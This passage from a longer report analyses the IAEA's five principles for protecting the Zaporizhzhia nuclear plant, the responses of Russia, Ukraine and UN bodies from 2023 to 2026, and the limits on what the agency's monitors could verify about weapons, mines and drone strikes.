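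Over nine months, the plan lost its boundary, its link to demilitarization and finally the agreement itself. It still included the promise not to shoot at the plant or from it, and the idea that the monitors would report on compliance.

### The five principles

The IAEA printed the text in its report to the Board of 31 May 2023. Slightly shortened, the principles are:

1. No one should attack the plant or attack from it. This applies in particular to the reactors, spent fuel storage, other critical infrastructure and personnel.
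2. No one should use the plant to store or base heavy weapons, which the text lists as tanks, multiple rocket launchers, and artillery with its munitions. The same goes for military personnel "that could be used for an attack from the plant".
3. No one should put off-site power at risk, and "all efforts should be made" to keep it available and secure at all times.
4. All structures, systems and components essential to the plant's safe and secure operation "should be protected from attacks or acts of sabotage".
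5. No one should take any action that undermines these principles.

The text names neither Russia nor Ukraine, although Grossi asked both to observe it. In practice some of the rules apply mostly to one of them.

**Attacks (principle 1).** Only Russia had forces at the plant, so only Russia could attack from it. Either army could attack the plant, and each accused the other of doing so. A shell or drone hitting the site, or a rocket fired from it, would breach the principle. Monitors on the site could see the damage from a hit and would probably hear a launcher firing from the grounds. They could not easily tell who had fired a shell, because they were nuclear specialists and, as Irish and Murphy noted, poorly equipped to work that out.

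Dropping the zone left a gap here. Firing a rocket launcher from a field just outside the fence is arguably not an attack "from" the plant, but a zone with a radius could have excluded the launcher. The reference to personnel, which one diplomat said was added late, protects the staff from attack but probably not from an arrest such as Murashov's.

**Weapons and soldiers (principle 2).** This principle binds whoever holds the plant, which means Russia. It should also be the easiest to check, because monitors would easily see a tank if they could get into the building where it is parked, but its wording causes difficulty.

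In mid-May, Irish and Murphy pointed out that "heavy weapons" had no clear definition. The final text defines the term with a list, and the "i.e." before it means that the list is complete. It omits armored personnel carriers, landmines, drones, machine guns and the military trucks that the IAEA had photographed in the turbine halls, so an army could keep all of these at the plant without clearly breaching the ban on heavy weapons. On the day Grossi presented the principles, he told reporters that his team had seen no heavy military equipment there, according to World Nuclear News' *Grossi says Zaporizhzhia principles 'step in right direction'*. Ukraine's ambassador told the Council that Russia had about 50 heavy weapons and 500 soldiers at the plant, according to UN News' *IAEA chief outlines five principles to avert nuclear ‘catastrophe’ in Ukraine*. The two statements may not conflict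 if the weapons were in places the monitors hadn't seen or if Ukraine was counting vehicles that Grossi's list leaves out.

The clause on personnel is looser still. In the text Grossi read out, it bans only personnel "that could be used for an attack from the plant". Two diplomats told Irish and Murphy in May that the principles would allow no military personnel at the plant, and a summary in Modern Power Systems around the time of the Council meeting also described the ban without that qualification, but these may have been short paraphrases of a longer draft. Russia was already arguing that its armed men there did not count as military personnel, and its ambassador told the Council that no one at the plant could be used for an attack.

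Read literally, the phrase is stricter than Russia's use of it. Article 56 of Additional Protocol I, the existing treaty rule, allows forces whose sole purpose is to defend a plant. Grossi's wording covers soldiers who could take part in an attack, whatever their purpose. Almost any armed soldier could, so the whole garrison would have to leave. But no one has the authority to impose that reading, and the phrase seems designed to leave room for a guard force. Armed sentries can therefore stay as long as Russia calls them guards, because monitors can't tell from counting them whether they "could be used for" an attack.

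**Off-site power (principle 3).** When Grossi spoke, the plant had lost all outside electricity seven times since the war began, most recently eight days earlier. For more than 12 of the previous 14 weeks, it had depended on a single line. The third principle forbids putting the supply at risk by any means, not only by attack, and asks for "all efforts" to maintain it. It binds both armies, and it applies well beyond the plant because the lines run through territory held by both.

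Shelling that cut a power line would be an obvious breach. An army that refused to let a repair crew through would arguably be in breach too, although the text doesn't mention repairs. Monitors would know almost at once that power had failed, because the diesel generators would start. But they could not see a break many kilometers away, or tell from the control room whether artillery, a storm or a fault had caused it.

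Much of the fourth principle repeats the first, but it adds sabotage, which could come from someone who works at the plant. A breach might be a cut cable or a disabled pump. Monitors walking through the plant could find such damage if they had access, but with staff and spare parts in short supply, they might not be able to tell sabotage from poor maintenance.

Grossi did not specify who must provide the protection. The natural candidate is whoever controls the site, so Russia could cite the fourth principle as a reason to keep the guards that the second principle is supposed to restrict. It is also unclear how far from the reactors the "structures" extend, and none of the principles mentions cooling water. That spring, Ukrainian officials warned that Russia was draining the Kakhovka Reservoir. Davenport (2023), in *IAEA Shifts Priorities for Zaporizhzhia*, reports that the water had fallen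 from its usual 16 meters to 13.8 in February, one meter above the level that Energoatom's head considered an emergency. The reservoir's dam gave way on 6 June, a week after Grossi's speech.

**Undermining the principles (principle 5).** The last principle binds everyone and could cover almost anything, such as keeping the monitors out of a turbine hall or blocking their replacements. A monitor could see a locked door, but someone would still have to argue that locking it undermined the principles. The monitors' own work rests on this weak basis because the other four principles include no right of access and no promise of safe passage, even though the February rotation had run a month late.

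### What the principles leave out

None of the five principles covers who should control the plant. Russia could therefore respond that it was already doing what Grossi proposed, while Ukraine said the list needed demilitarization and an end to the occupation. Grossi could not have had a list without this omission, because a principle that returned the plant to Ukraine would have ended the talks with Moscow, and one that accepted Russian management would have ended those with Kyiv.

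The principles also cover less of the plant's safety than the seven pillars, the general conditions that Grossi set out in March 2022. They address physical damage, essential equipment and off-site power, but not supply routes, radiation monitoring, emergency preparations or contact with the regulator. They forbid attacks on staff, but the pillars also call for operators to be free of "undue pressure", and nothing in the principles would stop a manager from threatening to dismiss an engineer who refused a Rosatom contract.

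The principles go further on military conduct, banning both attacks from the plant and the presence there of rocket launchers that would make such attacks possible. The IAEA could judge in May 2023 that the war had compromised all seven pillars at Zaporizhzhia without blaming either army. But most breaches of the principles would require someone to act, so reporting one immediately raises the question of who did it.

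The pillars are also based on standards that the agency's member states had already agreed on, whereas Grossi drew up the principles for this one plant after talking to the two governments fighting over it.

### A speech to the Council

Legally, the five principles are part of a speech. Grossi told the Council that they were "hereby established", as UNifeed's *UN / Ukraine Zaporizhia Nuclear Plant* (2023) records, and asked its members to support them "unambiguously". The members made statements but did not vote on a resolution. Neither Russia nor Ukraine signed anything, and there is no penalty for a breach.

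Grossi called the principles "commitments" in the same speech, but it is unclear who had committed to what. The United Nations' *Briefing Security Council, International Atomic Energy Agency Director Outlines Five Principles* records that Brazil's ambassador urged both parties to confirm individually their intention to adhere, which suggests they had not yet both done so. Grossi noted "nuances" in the statements but found general support for the agency's work. Afterwards he told reporters that the principles were the "bare minimum" and that he would try to "consolidate what we got today".

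Every principle also uses "should", which marks a recommendation in the IAEA's safety standards, rather than "shall", which marks a requirement. The law of war, including Article 56, still bound both armies, and the head of an agency with an advisory role in safety could not add to it in a speech.

Because the principles were not put to a vote, Russia could not veto them. Grossi also needed no signature from a government that might have attached conditions about sovereignty, and he could start at once. But this approach also left each government free to decide what the principles meant and whether it had accepted them.

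### The monitoring clause

At the end of his speech, Grossi said that the experts at the plant would report to him on whether the parties observed the principles, and that he would report any violations publicly. The following week he told the Board that this applied "from immediately" and promised to reinforce the mission (*IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors*).

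Under the framework that the IAEA had agreed with Ukraine's foreign ministry in autumn 2022, the monitors' tasks were technical. The agency had expected them to monitor military commitments only after the parties agreed on a protection zone. Grossi now gave them that job without an agreement, so they would be checking whether two armies followed rules that neither had formally accepted.

He argued that it would still help. He told reporters that nobody could guarantee in wartime that the principles would be respected "scrupulously", but the agency could now "report immediately" what was happening, from an authoritative source, and he believed this was "a deterrent factor". Reporting can deter an attacker only if the attacker expects to be embarrassed by it, which is much less likely if the report describes a crater without naming the army that made it.

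The clause did not settle whether Grossi would name anyone. He had promised to report violations, but had not said how much evidence he would need or how soon he would speak. On 15 June, Russia's envoy to the agency, Mikhail Ulyanov, pressed the point. He told the Russian state news agency TASS that the clause was an "obligation", and that it was "of fundamental importance" to Russia that the public statements identify unequivocally who was responsible. He added that it "remains to be seen" whether the IAEA would do so.

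## How Russia, Ukraine and the Security Council responded, 2023 to 2024

### The meeting of 30 May 2023

Grossi had briefed the Security Council on Ukraine four times before he presented the five principles, and he told its members that he considered this meeting the most important, according to the official record (UN Security Council, *9334e séance*, 2023). France and Ecuador requested the meeting, which Security Council Report counted as the Council's fourth on the plant and the first that Russia had not requested. It lasted an hour and 40 minutes. All 15 members spoke, as did Ukraine, which was not a member and had no vote.

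Russia and Ukraine accused each other in the days before the Council meeting. On 26 May, Ukraine's military intelligence service said that Russia would attack the plant itself within hours, announce a radiation leak and use the alarm to get a ceasefire that would stop Ukraine's counteroffensive. The same day, Russia's mission in Vienna sent the IAEA a note denying that Russia had violated the seven pillars. Russia's ambassador in New York asked the UN to circulate the note as a Council document (Nebenzia, 2023). In it, Russia said that it ensures the safety and security of "all its nuclear facilities" and counted the Zaporizhzhia plant among them. A rotation of the monitors due that weekend then did not take place. France's ambassador, Nathalie Broadhurst Estival, told the Council that access to the plant had become too difficult and held Russia alone responsible for the situation there.

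### Russia agrees without committing itself

Nebenzia said that Grossi's proposals were "in line with the measures that we've already been implementing for a long time". He denied that anyone had attacked from the plant or ever put heavy weapons or munitions there, World Nuclear News reported. He blamed Ukraine for the shelling and said he hoped the IAEA's staff would prove their impartiality by openly condemning it.

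He did not say that Russia would observe the five principles. Instead, he cited the older seven pillars and said that, in light of them, Russia would keep protecting the plant so that Kyiv and the "collective West" could not violate them. The pillars set no rules for soldiers, so this promise committed Russia to less than a promise to observe the five principles would have. He also promised "the most severe measures" if Ukraine attacked the plant, its power lines or the town of Enerhodar, as UNifeed recorded.

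Russia's claim that it already followed the principles still had some value for Grossi, because a government that says it follows a rule has conceded that the rule is reasonable and will find it awkward to attack later. But the claim also implied that Russia had nothing to change and no heavy weapons to remove from the plant. Russia even denied having military personnel there, according to *Russia, Ukraine fail to embrace IAEA plan to protect nuclear plant* (2023), a Reuters report carried by FBC News.

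Other members disputed his facts. The British ambassador, Barbara Woodward, said new imagery showed sandbagged fighting positions on the roofs of several reactor buildings, which suggested to her that the Russians had made the reactors part of their defenses. *IAEA Outlines Plan for Ukrainian Nuclear Reactor* (Davenport, 2023) reports that her American colleague, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, cited the same imagery. Even this evidence would not have proved a breach of Grossi's second principle, because Russia could still say that the men behind the sandbags were guards.

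### Ukraine asks for more

Ukraine's ambassador, Sergiy Kyslytsya, supported Grossi's aim of restoring nuclear safety. He said, however, that the principles were not enough for a plant that another state had occupied, and that full demilitarization and "de-occupation" had to accompany them. The United Nations summary of the meeting lists three things he wanted to add:

- the withdrawal of Russian troops and of all other Russian personnel who were at the plant illegally
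- guarantees of uninterrupted power to the plant from territory that the Ukrainian government controlled
- a humanitarian corridor so that managers, operators and repair crews could travel to and from the plant.

The first demand covered Rosatom's staff as well as the soldiers, so Russia could not accept it without giving up the plant. The second demand would have kept the plant on Ukraine's grid. This went beyond Grossi's principle on off-site power, which doesn't specify where the electricity should come from.

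The corridor was the most practical of the three. More than a third of the plant's original staff had left the area by April, and only a quarter of the maintenance workers were still on site. None of the five principles addressed the staff losses. Malta's ambassador, Francesca Maria Gatt, thought the idea deserved serious consideration. But Russia would have had to let in managers who answered to Kyiv, at a plant where Rosatom was pressing people to sign Russian contracts.

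Kyslytsya also offered the closest thing to a promise from either side that day. He said Ukraine had never taken, and would never take, any action that could lead to a nuclear incident at the plant. That is narrower than Grossi's first principle, which rules out an attack "of any kind". Ukraine's drone attacks on Russian tents at the plant in July 2022 would have violated Grossi's principle but arguably not Kyslytsya's promise.

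He went no further because, he told the Council, "one could hardly consider Russia to be a reliable partner," given how many treaties it had broken. If Ukraine had accepted the principles unconditionally, it would have given up any attack on the garrison in exchange for rules Russia said it was already following.

### What the other members said

Eight of the other 14 members called on Russia to withdraw or to give the plant back. The rest took several different positions.

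| Members | On Grossi's plan | What else they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Switzerland, Ecuador, United States, France | Spoke in favor of the five principles | Russian withdrawal, or the plant's return to Ukraine |
| United Kingdom, Japan, Albania, Malta | Spoke mainly about the occupation; all but Albania also praised the agency's work | The same |
| China | Supported the five principles | Renewed dialogue and a political settlement |
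| Brazil | Called the principles the best protection until the fighting ends | Each party to confirm individually that it would adhere |
| Ghana | Wanted the seven pillars fully implemented | A demilitarized zone in and around the plant |
| Gabon | Urged cooperation with the IAEA | An agreed security zone |
| United Arab Emirates, Mozambique | Stressed the danger of an accident | Respect for the law of war (UAE); an end to the fighting and direct talks (Mozambique) |

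Council members who wanted Russia to leave the plant meant different things by that demand. Woodward argued that nobody could ensure the plant's safety as long as Russia controlled it. If she was right, the principles could at best reduce the danger. Gatt welcomed the monitors but did not regard their presence as a solution either. She complained that Rosatom had still not let them into the neighbouring coal-fired power station, which had supplied the plant's backup power, despite its assurances that it would.

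Switzerland and Ecuador also wanted Russian troops to leave, but they thought both armies could start following the principles immediately. The Swiss foreign minister, Ignazio Cassis, who chaired the meeting, called the approach pragmatic and asked Russia and Ukraine to implement all five. Ecuador's ambassador, Hernán Pérez Loose, said the principles were only a minimum, but an essential one. He also wanted the monitors to have safe and unrestricted access at all times, which Grossi's text does not require. Asking both armies to start immediately seems the more useful position, because Russia was not about to leave and the plant had lost power eight days earlier.

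China's ambassador, Geng Shuang, clearly supported the principles. He added that Zaporizhzhia was only one part of the crisis and that its fate depended on a political settlement, which required the two sides to meet each other halfway. He said countries with influence should stop "pouring oil on the fire", but did not name those countries or say who was shelling the plant.

Brazil's ambassador, João Genésio de Almeida Filho, came closest to identifying what was missing when he called for Russia and Ukraine each to tell the IAEA that they intended to adhere to the principles. He cited the joint agency through which Brazil and Argentina account for each other's nuclear material as an example of technical cooperation building trust. The comparison is a little optimistic, since Brazil and Argentina were not at war when they set up the agency.

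Ghana's ambassador, Khalilah Hackman, asked for a demilitarized zone in and around the plant. This was the most ambitious version of the plan that Grossi had tried to negotiate over the winter and had dropped two months earlier. Gabon also still wanted the parties to agree on a zone.

### Did the Council support the principles?

Grossi told reporters afterwards that he had received "clear expressions of support". A week later the IAEA said that he had briefed the Council and "received support for the five basic principles". World Nuclear News went further and referred to "the agreement". Reuters began its report, which FBC News carried, by noting that neither Russia nor Ukraine had committed to respect the principles.

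The IAEA's sentence is fair if it means that many of those present spoke well of the plan. At least five members, including China and the United States, expressly supported the five principles, and nobody opposed them. But some of the support was vague. Several speakers praised the seven pillars or the agency's courage but said little about the five principles. The UN's summary also confuses the two lists at one point, referring to the agency's "five pillars".

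The Council as a body took no position on the principles on 30 May. It didn't adopt a resolution, which can bind every UN member, or issue a statement through its president, which requires all 15 members to agree to the words. Grossi had only speeches by individual governments, any of which could change its mind without breaking an obligation.

Most of the speeches also came from governments that, like Switzerland's, could endorse a rule against shelling the plant but had no forces near it. Only Russia and Ukraine could carry out the principles, and neither gave Brazil the confirmation it had asked for. Russia had described its past conduct, and Ukraine had made a narrower promise of its own.

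Any Security Council resolution ordering Russian troops out of the plant would have failed. Under the UN Charter, a resolution needs nine votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members, one of which is Russia. The Charter does require a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on settling it peacefully, but members have hardly ever insisted on this.

It's less clear that Russia would have vetoed a resolution containing only the five principles. Nebenzia had just said that Russia was already doing what the principles required, so a veto would have been embarrassing. But Ukraine and its allies had little reason to propose such a resolution, because binding rules for the plant that did not mention the occupation could look like acceptance of it. They wanted a text that did mention it, which Russia would have vetoed.

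### Votes without a veto

Governments that wanted a formal demand on Russia took it to the IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors and the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto. They won every vote, but neither body can order Russia to leave.

| Date | Body | For | Against | Abstaining | Main demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 September 2022 | IAEA Board | 26 | 2 | 7 | Russia must stop all actions against and at the plant |
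| 17 November 2022 | IAEA Board | 24 | 2 | 7 | Russia must withdraw from the plant immediately |
| 7 March 2024 | IAEA Board | 20 | 2 | 12 | The plant must return to Ukrainian control, and monitors need access |
| 11 July 2024 | General Assembly | 99 | 9 | 60 | The same, with full access for the monitors until then |
| 12 December 2024 | IAEA Board | 22 | 2 | 10 | No attacks on substations that supply nuclear plants |
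| 5 March 2026 | IAEA Board | 20 | 4 | 10 | Concern over attacks on Ukraine's power grid |

The IAEA Board's September 2022 vote came nine days after Grossi published his first findings from the plant. Poland and Canada initiated the resolution, which deplored the continuing presence of Russian forces and Rosatom personnel, according to Gov.pl's *The IAEA Board of Governors calls upon Russia to cease all actions*. Russia and China voted against it. Egypt, South Africa, Senegal, Burundi, Vietnam, India and Pakistan abstained, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA board calls for Russia to hand over control of Zaporizhzhia*. Russia's mission said that the West had "pushed through" the text and that "the majority of humanity refused to support it". The second claim was about population, since three-quarters of the Board had voted in favor.

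Two months later, after Russia claimed ownership of the plant, Canada and Finland proposed a resolution demanding that Russia withdraw immediately. Two countries were absent from the vote, according to Cyprus Mail's *UN nuclear watchdog board again urges Russia to end actions* (2022).

The March 2024 resolution matters most for the monitors because it was the Board's first on Ukraine since Grossi announced the five principles. Most of it is about the occupation. The Board called for all unauthorized personnel to leave and for the plant to return to "the full control of the competent Ukrainian authorities". Its concerns included too few qualified staff, gaps in maintenance and the replanting of anti-personnel mines between the plant's inner and outer fences.

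The Board was cautious about the principles themselves. It noted "the importance" of Grossi's announcement but stressed that implementing them must fully respect Ukraine's sovereignty and territorial integrity. That wording protected Ukraine against the argument that Russia's running of the plant had become normal under five agreed rules. The Board also emphasized that the monitors needed "timely and appropriate access" to all areas important for safety, so that they could confirm that the principles were being observed "at all times". It asked Grossi to keep reporting on this, according to the text published by the IAEA.

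These two paragraphs are the closest thing the monitoring has to a formal mandate. It had rested on Grossi's own announcement until the agency's Board of Governors asked for the reports and said what the monitors needed to write them. But the Board addressed its instruction to Grossi and did not call on Russia or Ukraine to observe the five principles. Russia could still refuse the access the Board wanted.

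Russia rejected the resolution and praised the mission in the same week. On the eve of the vote, its foreign ministry thanked Grossi for his visits and for stationing experts at the plant. It also said it regarded any call to return the plant to Ukraine, or place it under international control, as an infringement of Russia's sovereignty. Mikhail Ulyanov, Russia's envoy in Vienna, said the 20 countries that backed the text had clearly exceeded what either the Board or the IAEA as a whole is authorized to do, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA governors resolution on Zaporizhzhia criticised by Russia*.

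Ulyanov's objection has some merit, because a technical agency shouldn't decide who owns land. But the Board had anticipated this and gave reasons within its own field. Ukraine's regulator issued the plant's operating license, and the agency carries out its safeguards checks there under a treaty with Ukraine. For both reasons, the agency can't treat Rosatom as the lawful operator.

China voted against this resolution too, although it had supported the five principles in New York the previous May. The two positions are consistent if China supported only the rules of conduct and not the demand that Russia leave. Even so, the vote shows that a supportive speech in the Council was a poor guide to how a country would later vote.

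### The General Assembly, July 2024

Ukraine next took its case to the General Assembly, where all 193 UN members can vote. On 11 July 2024 the Assembly demanded that Russia immediately return the plant and withdraw its military and other unauthorized personnel. Until then, the Assembly said, Russia should give the monitors "timely and full access" to every area important for safety, which was stronger wording than the Board's "appropriate". The Assembly also called for an immediate end to Russian attacks on Ukraine's critical energy infrastructure.

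The UN General Assembly's *Safety and security of nuclear facilities of Ukraine* (2024) received 99 votes in favor, just over half the membership, according to its catalogue entry. The nine votes against came from Russia, Belarus, Burundi, Cuba, Eritrea, Mali, Nicaragua, North Korea and Syria. Sixty countries abstained, and about two dozen did not vote.

Hardly any of the countries that withheld support from the General Assembly resolution demanding that Russia return the plant defended the occupation. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Resolution Demanding Russian Federation Immediately Return Full Control* gives their reasons. Cuba and Syria complained about how Ukraine and its co-sponsors had drafted the text, and Russia said the sponsors had refused to consider any amendments. China abstained because it thought the resolution put too little weight on a political settlement.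 South Africa said that such technical matters belonged with the IAEA, though it had also abstained there in September 2022. Mexico abstained but noted that the law of war expressly prohibits attacks on nuclear facilities. Ghana had asked for a demilitarized zone the year before, and it voted for the resolution although it disliked the text's "politically inspired elements".

These explanations suggest that a resolution limited to the monitors' access and the five principles might have won far more votes. Ukraine had little interest in one, since its main complaint was the occupation. In any case, Assembly resolutions of this kind are only recommendations. A September 2024 text for the IAEA's General Conference, the yearly meeting of all its member states, expressed "grave concern" that Russia had not heeded the Board's earlier calls to withdraw (IAEA (2024)).

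### Later votes

In December 2024 Ukraine proposed a narrower resolution. The Ukrainian Energy Ministry's *The IAEA Board of Governors adopted a Ukrainian resolution* (2024) reported that Ukraine had called an extraordinary session of the Board about attacks on the electrical substations that supply its nuclear plants. Novyny.LIVE's *IAEA Board of Governors approves Ukraine's resolution on energy security* reported that the drafters left out Russia's name to attract more support, particularly from China, but China still voted against it. The resolution won only two more votes than the March resolution, in which the Board had told Russia to leave.

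Votes for the Board's resolutions on the war have gradually fallen, from 26 in September 2022 to 20 in March 2026. Some of this may reflect only turnover, because the IAEA's members replace part of the Board every year, but the United States did change its position. In May 2023, US ambassador Thomas-Greenfield told the Council that it was "entirely within Moscow's control to avert a nuclear catastrophe". In March 2026, the United States joined Russia, China and Niger in voting against a resolution about strikes on the Ukrainian grid. It was the Board's seventh resolution on the war and the first that Washington had opposed, according to Murphy (2026), in *US opposes IAEA board resolution condemning attacks on Ukraine's power grid*. *What is known about IAEA's adoption of pro-Ukrainian resolution*, from the Russian state news agency TASS, cites a source who said the resolution would have no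 legal consequences.

Six months later, 63 countries voted for another IAEA resolution, which demanded the plant's demilitarization and its return to Ukrainian control, according to UNN's *Резолюцию по ядерной безопасности Украины поддержали 63 страны* (2026). Kyslytsya had asked the Council to add both demands to the principles in May 2023.

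## What the monitors could verify, and why the IAEA names no attacker, 2023 to 2026

Grossi had promised to report any violation of the five principles, so the agency's monitors at the plant had two jobs. They had to check what the Russian army was keeping there, which they could do only if soldiers let them in. They also had to report attacks on the plant. They could usually find the damage easily, but it was hard to tell who had caused it.

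### Trucks in the turbine halls

Kyslytsya, Ukraine's ambassador to the UN, told the Security Council on 30 May 2023 that Russia had about 50 heavy weapons at the plant. Grossi's team had seen none there. Kyslytsya also said that equipment, ammunition and explosives were in the turbine halls of Units 1, 2 and 4, according to Espreso's *ZNPP security should include complete demilitarization and deoccupation* (2023). Security Council Report noted that month that Ukraine and its allies were accusing Russia of launching attacks from the site, knowing that Ukraine would not risk firing back.

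A turbine hall is the long building next to a reactor where steam drives the generator. Satellites can't see vehicles parked inside, so the monitors had to inspect the halls in person. At the end of June 2023 they were still waiting to see parts of them. In July they toured four of the six units, ending with Unit 2 on the 17th and Unit 4 on the 18th. In each, they checked the main and emergency control rooms, the reactor hall, the spent fuel pool, the electrical cabinets of the safety systems and the turbine hall. They found transport trucks in the turbine halls of Units 1, 2 and 4, but no heavy military equipment and no visible sign of mines or explosives, according to the IAEA's *Update 174* (2023).

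Those were the three halls Kyslytsya had named, so Ukraine evidently knew where the Russians parked. He may also have been right about the weapons, but the matching locations don't prove it. The Russians had time to remove any rocket launchers in the seven weeks between his speech and the last of these visits. Alternatively, Ukraine may have included the trucks in its count.

The monitors could not tell which of these explanations was correct. They could report what was in the halls on the days they came, and the second principle's list of heavy weapons does not include trucks, so Grossi had no clear violation to announce. He did not claim that there had been none, either. On 30 June he said that his team needed full access before it could confirm that nobody had violated the principles, according to the IAEA's *Update 168* (2023).

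### Mines at the pond and inside the fence

The worry about mines began with the cooling pond, one of the main bodies of water the plant had left after the Kakhovka dam gave way on 6 June 2023 and the reservoir drained. Reports soon followed that someone had mined the pond. The IAEA replied on 21 June that no mines were found there during Grossi's visit the week before (Boyko 2023, *IAEA*), but that it knew of earlier mines outside the plant's perimeter and at particular places inside.

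One visit by the head of the agency is weak evidence about whether a large pond is mined. On 30 June the monitors inspected some sections of the pond's perimeter and the gate of a nearby channel that also held water for the plant. They saw no mines, but they were still waiting to see other parts of the cooling system.

During a walkdown on 23 July 2023, the monitors found directional anti-personnel mines in the buffer zone between the plant's inner and outer fences. The IAEA reported that the mines faced away from the site, in a restricted area that operating staff could not enter. Directional mines throw their fragments one way, so an army would lay them like this against people trying to get in. Grossi said his team had been told that placing them was a military decision, according to VOA's *Latest in Ukraine IAEA Says Mines Found at Nuclear Plant Site* (2023).

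He also judged that explosives on the site were inconsistent with the agency's safety standards and put more psychological pressure on the staff, but that a detonation should not affect the plant's safety systems, as quoted in Energoatom's *IAEA experts have observed directional anti-personnel mines at ZNPP site* (2023). When the monitors checked again on 1 August, the mines were still there.

The monitors' finding on the mines was about as complete as any they made. They knew what they were, where they lay and which way they pointed. Nobody had to investigate who had put the mines there, since the Russian army controlled the zone and the monitors had heard that the decision was a military one. But the five principles don't include landmines in their list of heavy weapons, so Grossi cited the agency's older standards instead. The mines stayed where they were because the IAEA had no power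 to have them removed.

### Four weeks to reach a roof

On 4 July 2023 Russia and Ukraine accused each other of plotting to stage an attack on the plant, according to Reuters' *Russia yet to grant access to Zaporizhzhia nuclear reactor roofs* (2023). Ukraine said Russian troops had put objects resembling explosives on the roofs. The next day the IAEA publicly asked to see the roofs of Units 3 and 4, as well as parts of the turbine halls and cooling system. Grossi said independent reporting was crucial at a time of "unconfirmed allegations and counter allegations", according to the IAEA's *Update 171* (2023).

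Monitors are supposed to be good for checking claims like this one, which was about a specific place a few minutes' climb from where they worked. They could have settled it by going up that afternoon.

In mid-July 2023, the IAEA's experts were still waiting for access to the two reactor roofs, according to the agency's *Update 173* (2023). They were still waiting on 20 July, although the Russians had by then let them into the turbine halls. They reached the two roofs on the afternoon of 3 August. The next day, the agency announced in *Update 177* (2023) that they had seen no mines or explosives there or on the turbine hall roofs, which they could see clearly from above. Grossi welcomed the news that his experts had "finally" been let up. The agency was still requesting access to the other four reactor roofs.

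The monitors saw that the roofs of Units 3 and 4 were clear on 3 August. They could not determine whether explosives had been there on 4 July, because anyone who put them there would have had four weeks to remove them. If the roofs were clear all along, the delay also hurt Russia, which chose not to show within a day that Ukraine's claim was false.

The Russians may have been hiding something else on the roofs, such as the sandbagged fighting positions that the British ambassador had described in May. The agency's August statement covered explosives but not soldiers, so it neither confirms nor rules out those positions. Soldiers on a reactor roof would bear more directly on the second principle than explosives would.

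### The drone strikes of April 2024

When a weapon hits a nuclear plant, inspectors can try to find out what it damaged, what kind of weapon it was and who sent it. To confirm damage, engineers need to reach the spot. To identify the weapon, they need fragments and someone who can recognize them. To identify the attacker, they need to know where the weapon came from and who controlled it, and hardly any of that evidence is at the plant.

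On 7 April 2024 several drones struck the site. The monitors visited the impact locations and confirmed the strikes. They found scorch marks on the domed roof of the Unit 6 reactor building and, elsewhere, bloodstains beside a damaged military vehicle. The damage to Unit 6 was superficial, but the IAEA's *DG Updates* called the strikes a serious incident that had endangered nuclear safety and security.

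Two days later the evidence was weaker. The monitors heard bursts of rifle fire and then a loud explosion at 11:05 a.m. The plant later said that an incoming drone had detonated on the roof of its training center at that time, according to the IAEA's *Update 221* (2024). The times matched, so something had certainly exploded. But Ukraine denied attacking the plant and accused Russia of staging the strikes, and the monitors could not tell from the sound of guards firing at a drone who was flying it.

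Grossi attended an extraordinary meeting of the IAEA Board within days. He called the attacks "reckless" and said they must not open "a new and gravely dangerous front of the war", according to the IAEA's *Update 222* (2024). On 15 April he briefed the Security Council, where Russia and Ukraine blamed each other. Grossi did not blame either country.

Reporters in New York asked him about that. He answered that his agency consisted of inspectors and that it would need "indisputable evidence" that a weapon or its remains had come "from a certain place" before it could name an attacker, as quoted in World Nuclear News' *IAEA says turbine building damage 'consistent with impact of a drone'*. This is a very demanding standard. The monitors had confirmed the damage, and nobody disputed that drones had caused it, but they had no way to trace a drone to the person who launched it.

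After that, the monitors' own evidence was often even weaker. In 2025 they heard gunfire that coincided with what the agency called a "purported" drone attack on the training center, the third reported there that year. The plant told them that a drone had hit the roof, but it wasn't immediately clear whether it had struck the building or crashed onto it, according to IAEA's *Update 292* (2025). A few months later the plant told them that six drones had been involved in an attack near the cooling pond that damaged several vehicles. The monitors visited three days later and saw burnt grass, according to IAEA's *Update 299* (2025). The grass showed that there had been a fire, but the agency had only the management's word that drones were involved.

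### A burning tower and a damaged car

On 11 August 2024 a fire broke out in one of the plant's two cooling towers. The monitors saw thick black smoke and heard explosions. Plant staff told them a drone had hit the tower. Zelenskyy said the Russians had started the fire, and a local Ukrainian official said they had burned tires.

The monitors inspected the tower the next day. They found no drone remains or tires at its base, where the debris looked undisturbed. They thought the fire had probably not started at the base, and that the worst damage was inside the tower about ten meters up. These findings were slight evidence against the simplest version of each side's account, but they confirmed neither, and the agency could not say what had caused the fire.

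In this case the monitors confirmed the damage but could not identify a weapon, or even establish that one had been used. Grossi described a later strike, in June 2026, as the first time since April 2024 that military activity had directly affected the site, which left out the tower fire. Either he didn't count the tower as part of the site or, more likely, he would not call the fire an attack when his experts hadn't been able to show that it was.

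On 10 December 2024, a drone hit an IAEA vehicle during a rotation of monitors, wrecking the back of it but hurting nobody. Zelenskyy called it a deliberate Russian strike and wanted a clear response from the IAEA. Moscow blamed Ukraine. Grossi condemned the attack as unacceptable but did not say who was responsible, even though the agency itself was the victim.

The IAEA's own staff witnessed this attack and had the damaged car, so they did not need a plant manager or guard to give them access to the evidence. They knew that a drone had hit the car. But both armies fly small attack drones, often built from the same commercial parts, and the damage to a car does not show where the drone was launched. More access to the scene would therefore not have identified the attacker, though lack of access had been the monitors' main difficulty in 2023.

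### The hole in Unit 6

On Saturday 30 May 2026 the plant told the IAEA that a drone had hit the turbine building of Unit 6 and made a hole in its wall. It would be the first drone attack inside the perimeter for more than two years, according to ABC News (2026). On Sunday morning the monitors saw damage to a metal access hatch several levels up, a few pieces of debris on the ground and some burned optical fiber. During the visit they heard gunfire and nearby drones, and had to take shelter.

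The agency concluded that what its experts saw was "consistent with the impact of a drone" and asked for them to see inside the building, which is next to the reactor. Later inspections documented the hole in the wall and damage to the metal cladding of an empty pipe a few meters from it, according to Euromaidan Press' *IAEA documents military activity near all Ukraine's nuclear sites*.

The fiber was the best clue to a weapon that the monitors had reported in any of these cases. Some attack drones trail a thin glass cable that carries the pilot's commands, which radio jamming cannot block. An investigator could in principle follow the cable back towards the pilot, but this one was burned, and the people looking at it were sheltering from other drones. Both armies use fiber-guided drones, so the find supported the claim about the type of weapon but did not show who had flown it.

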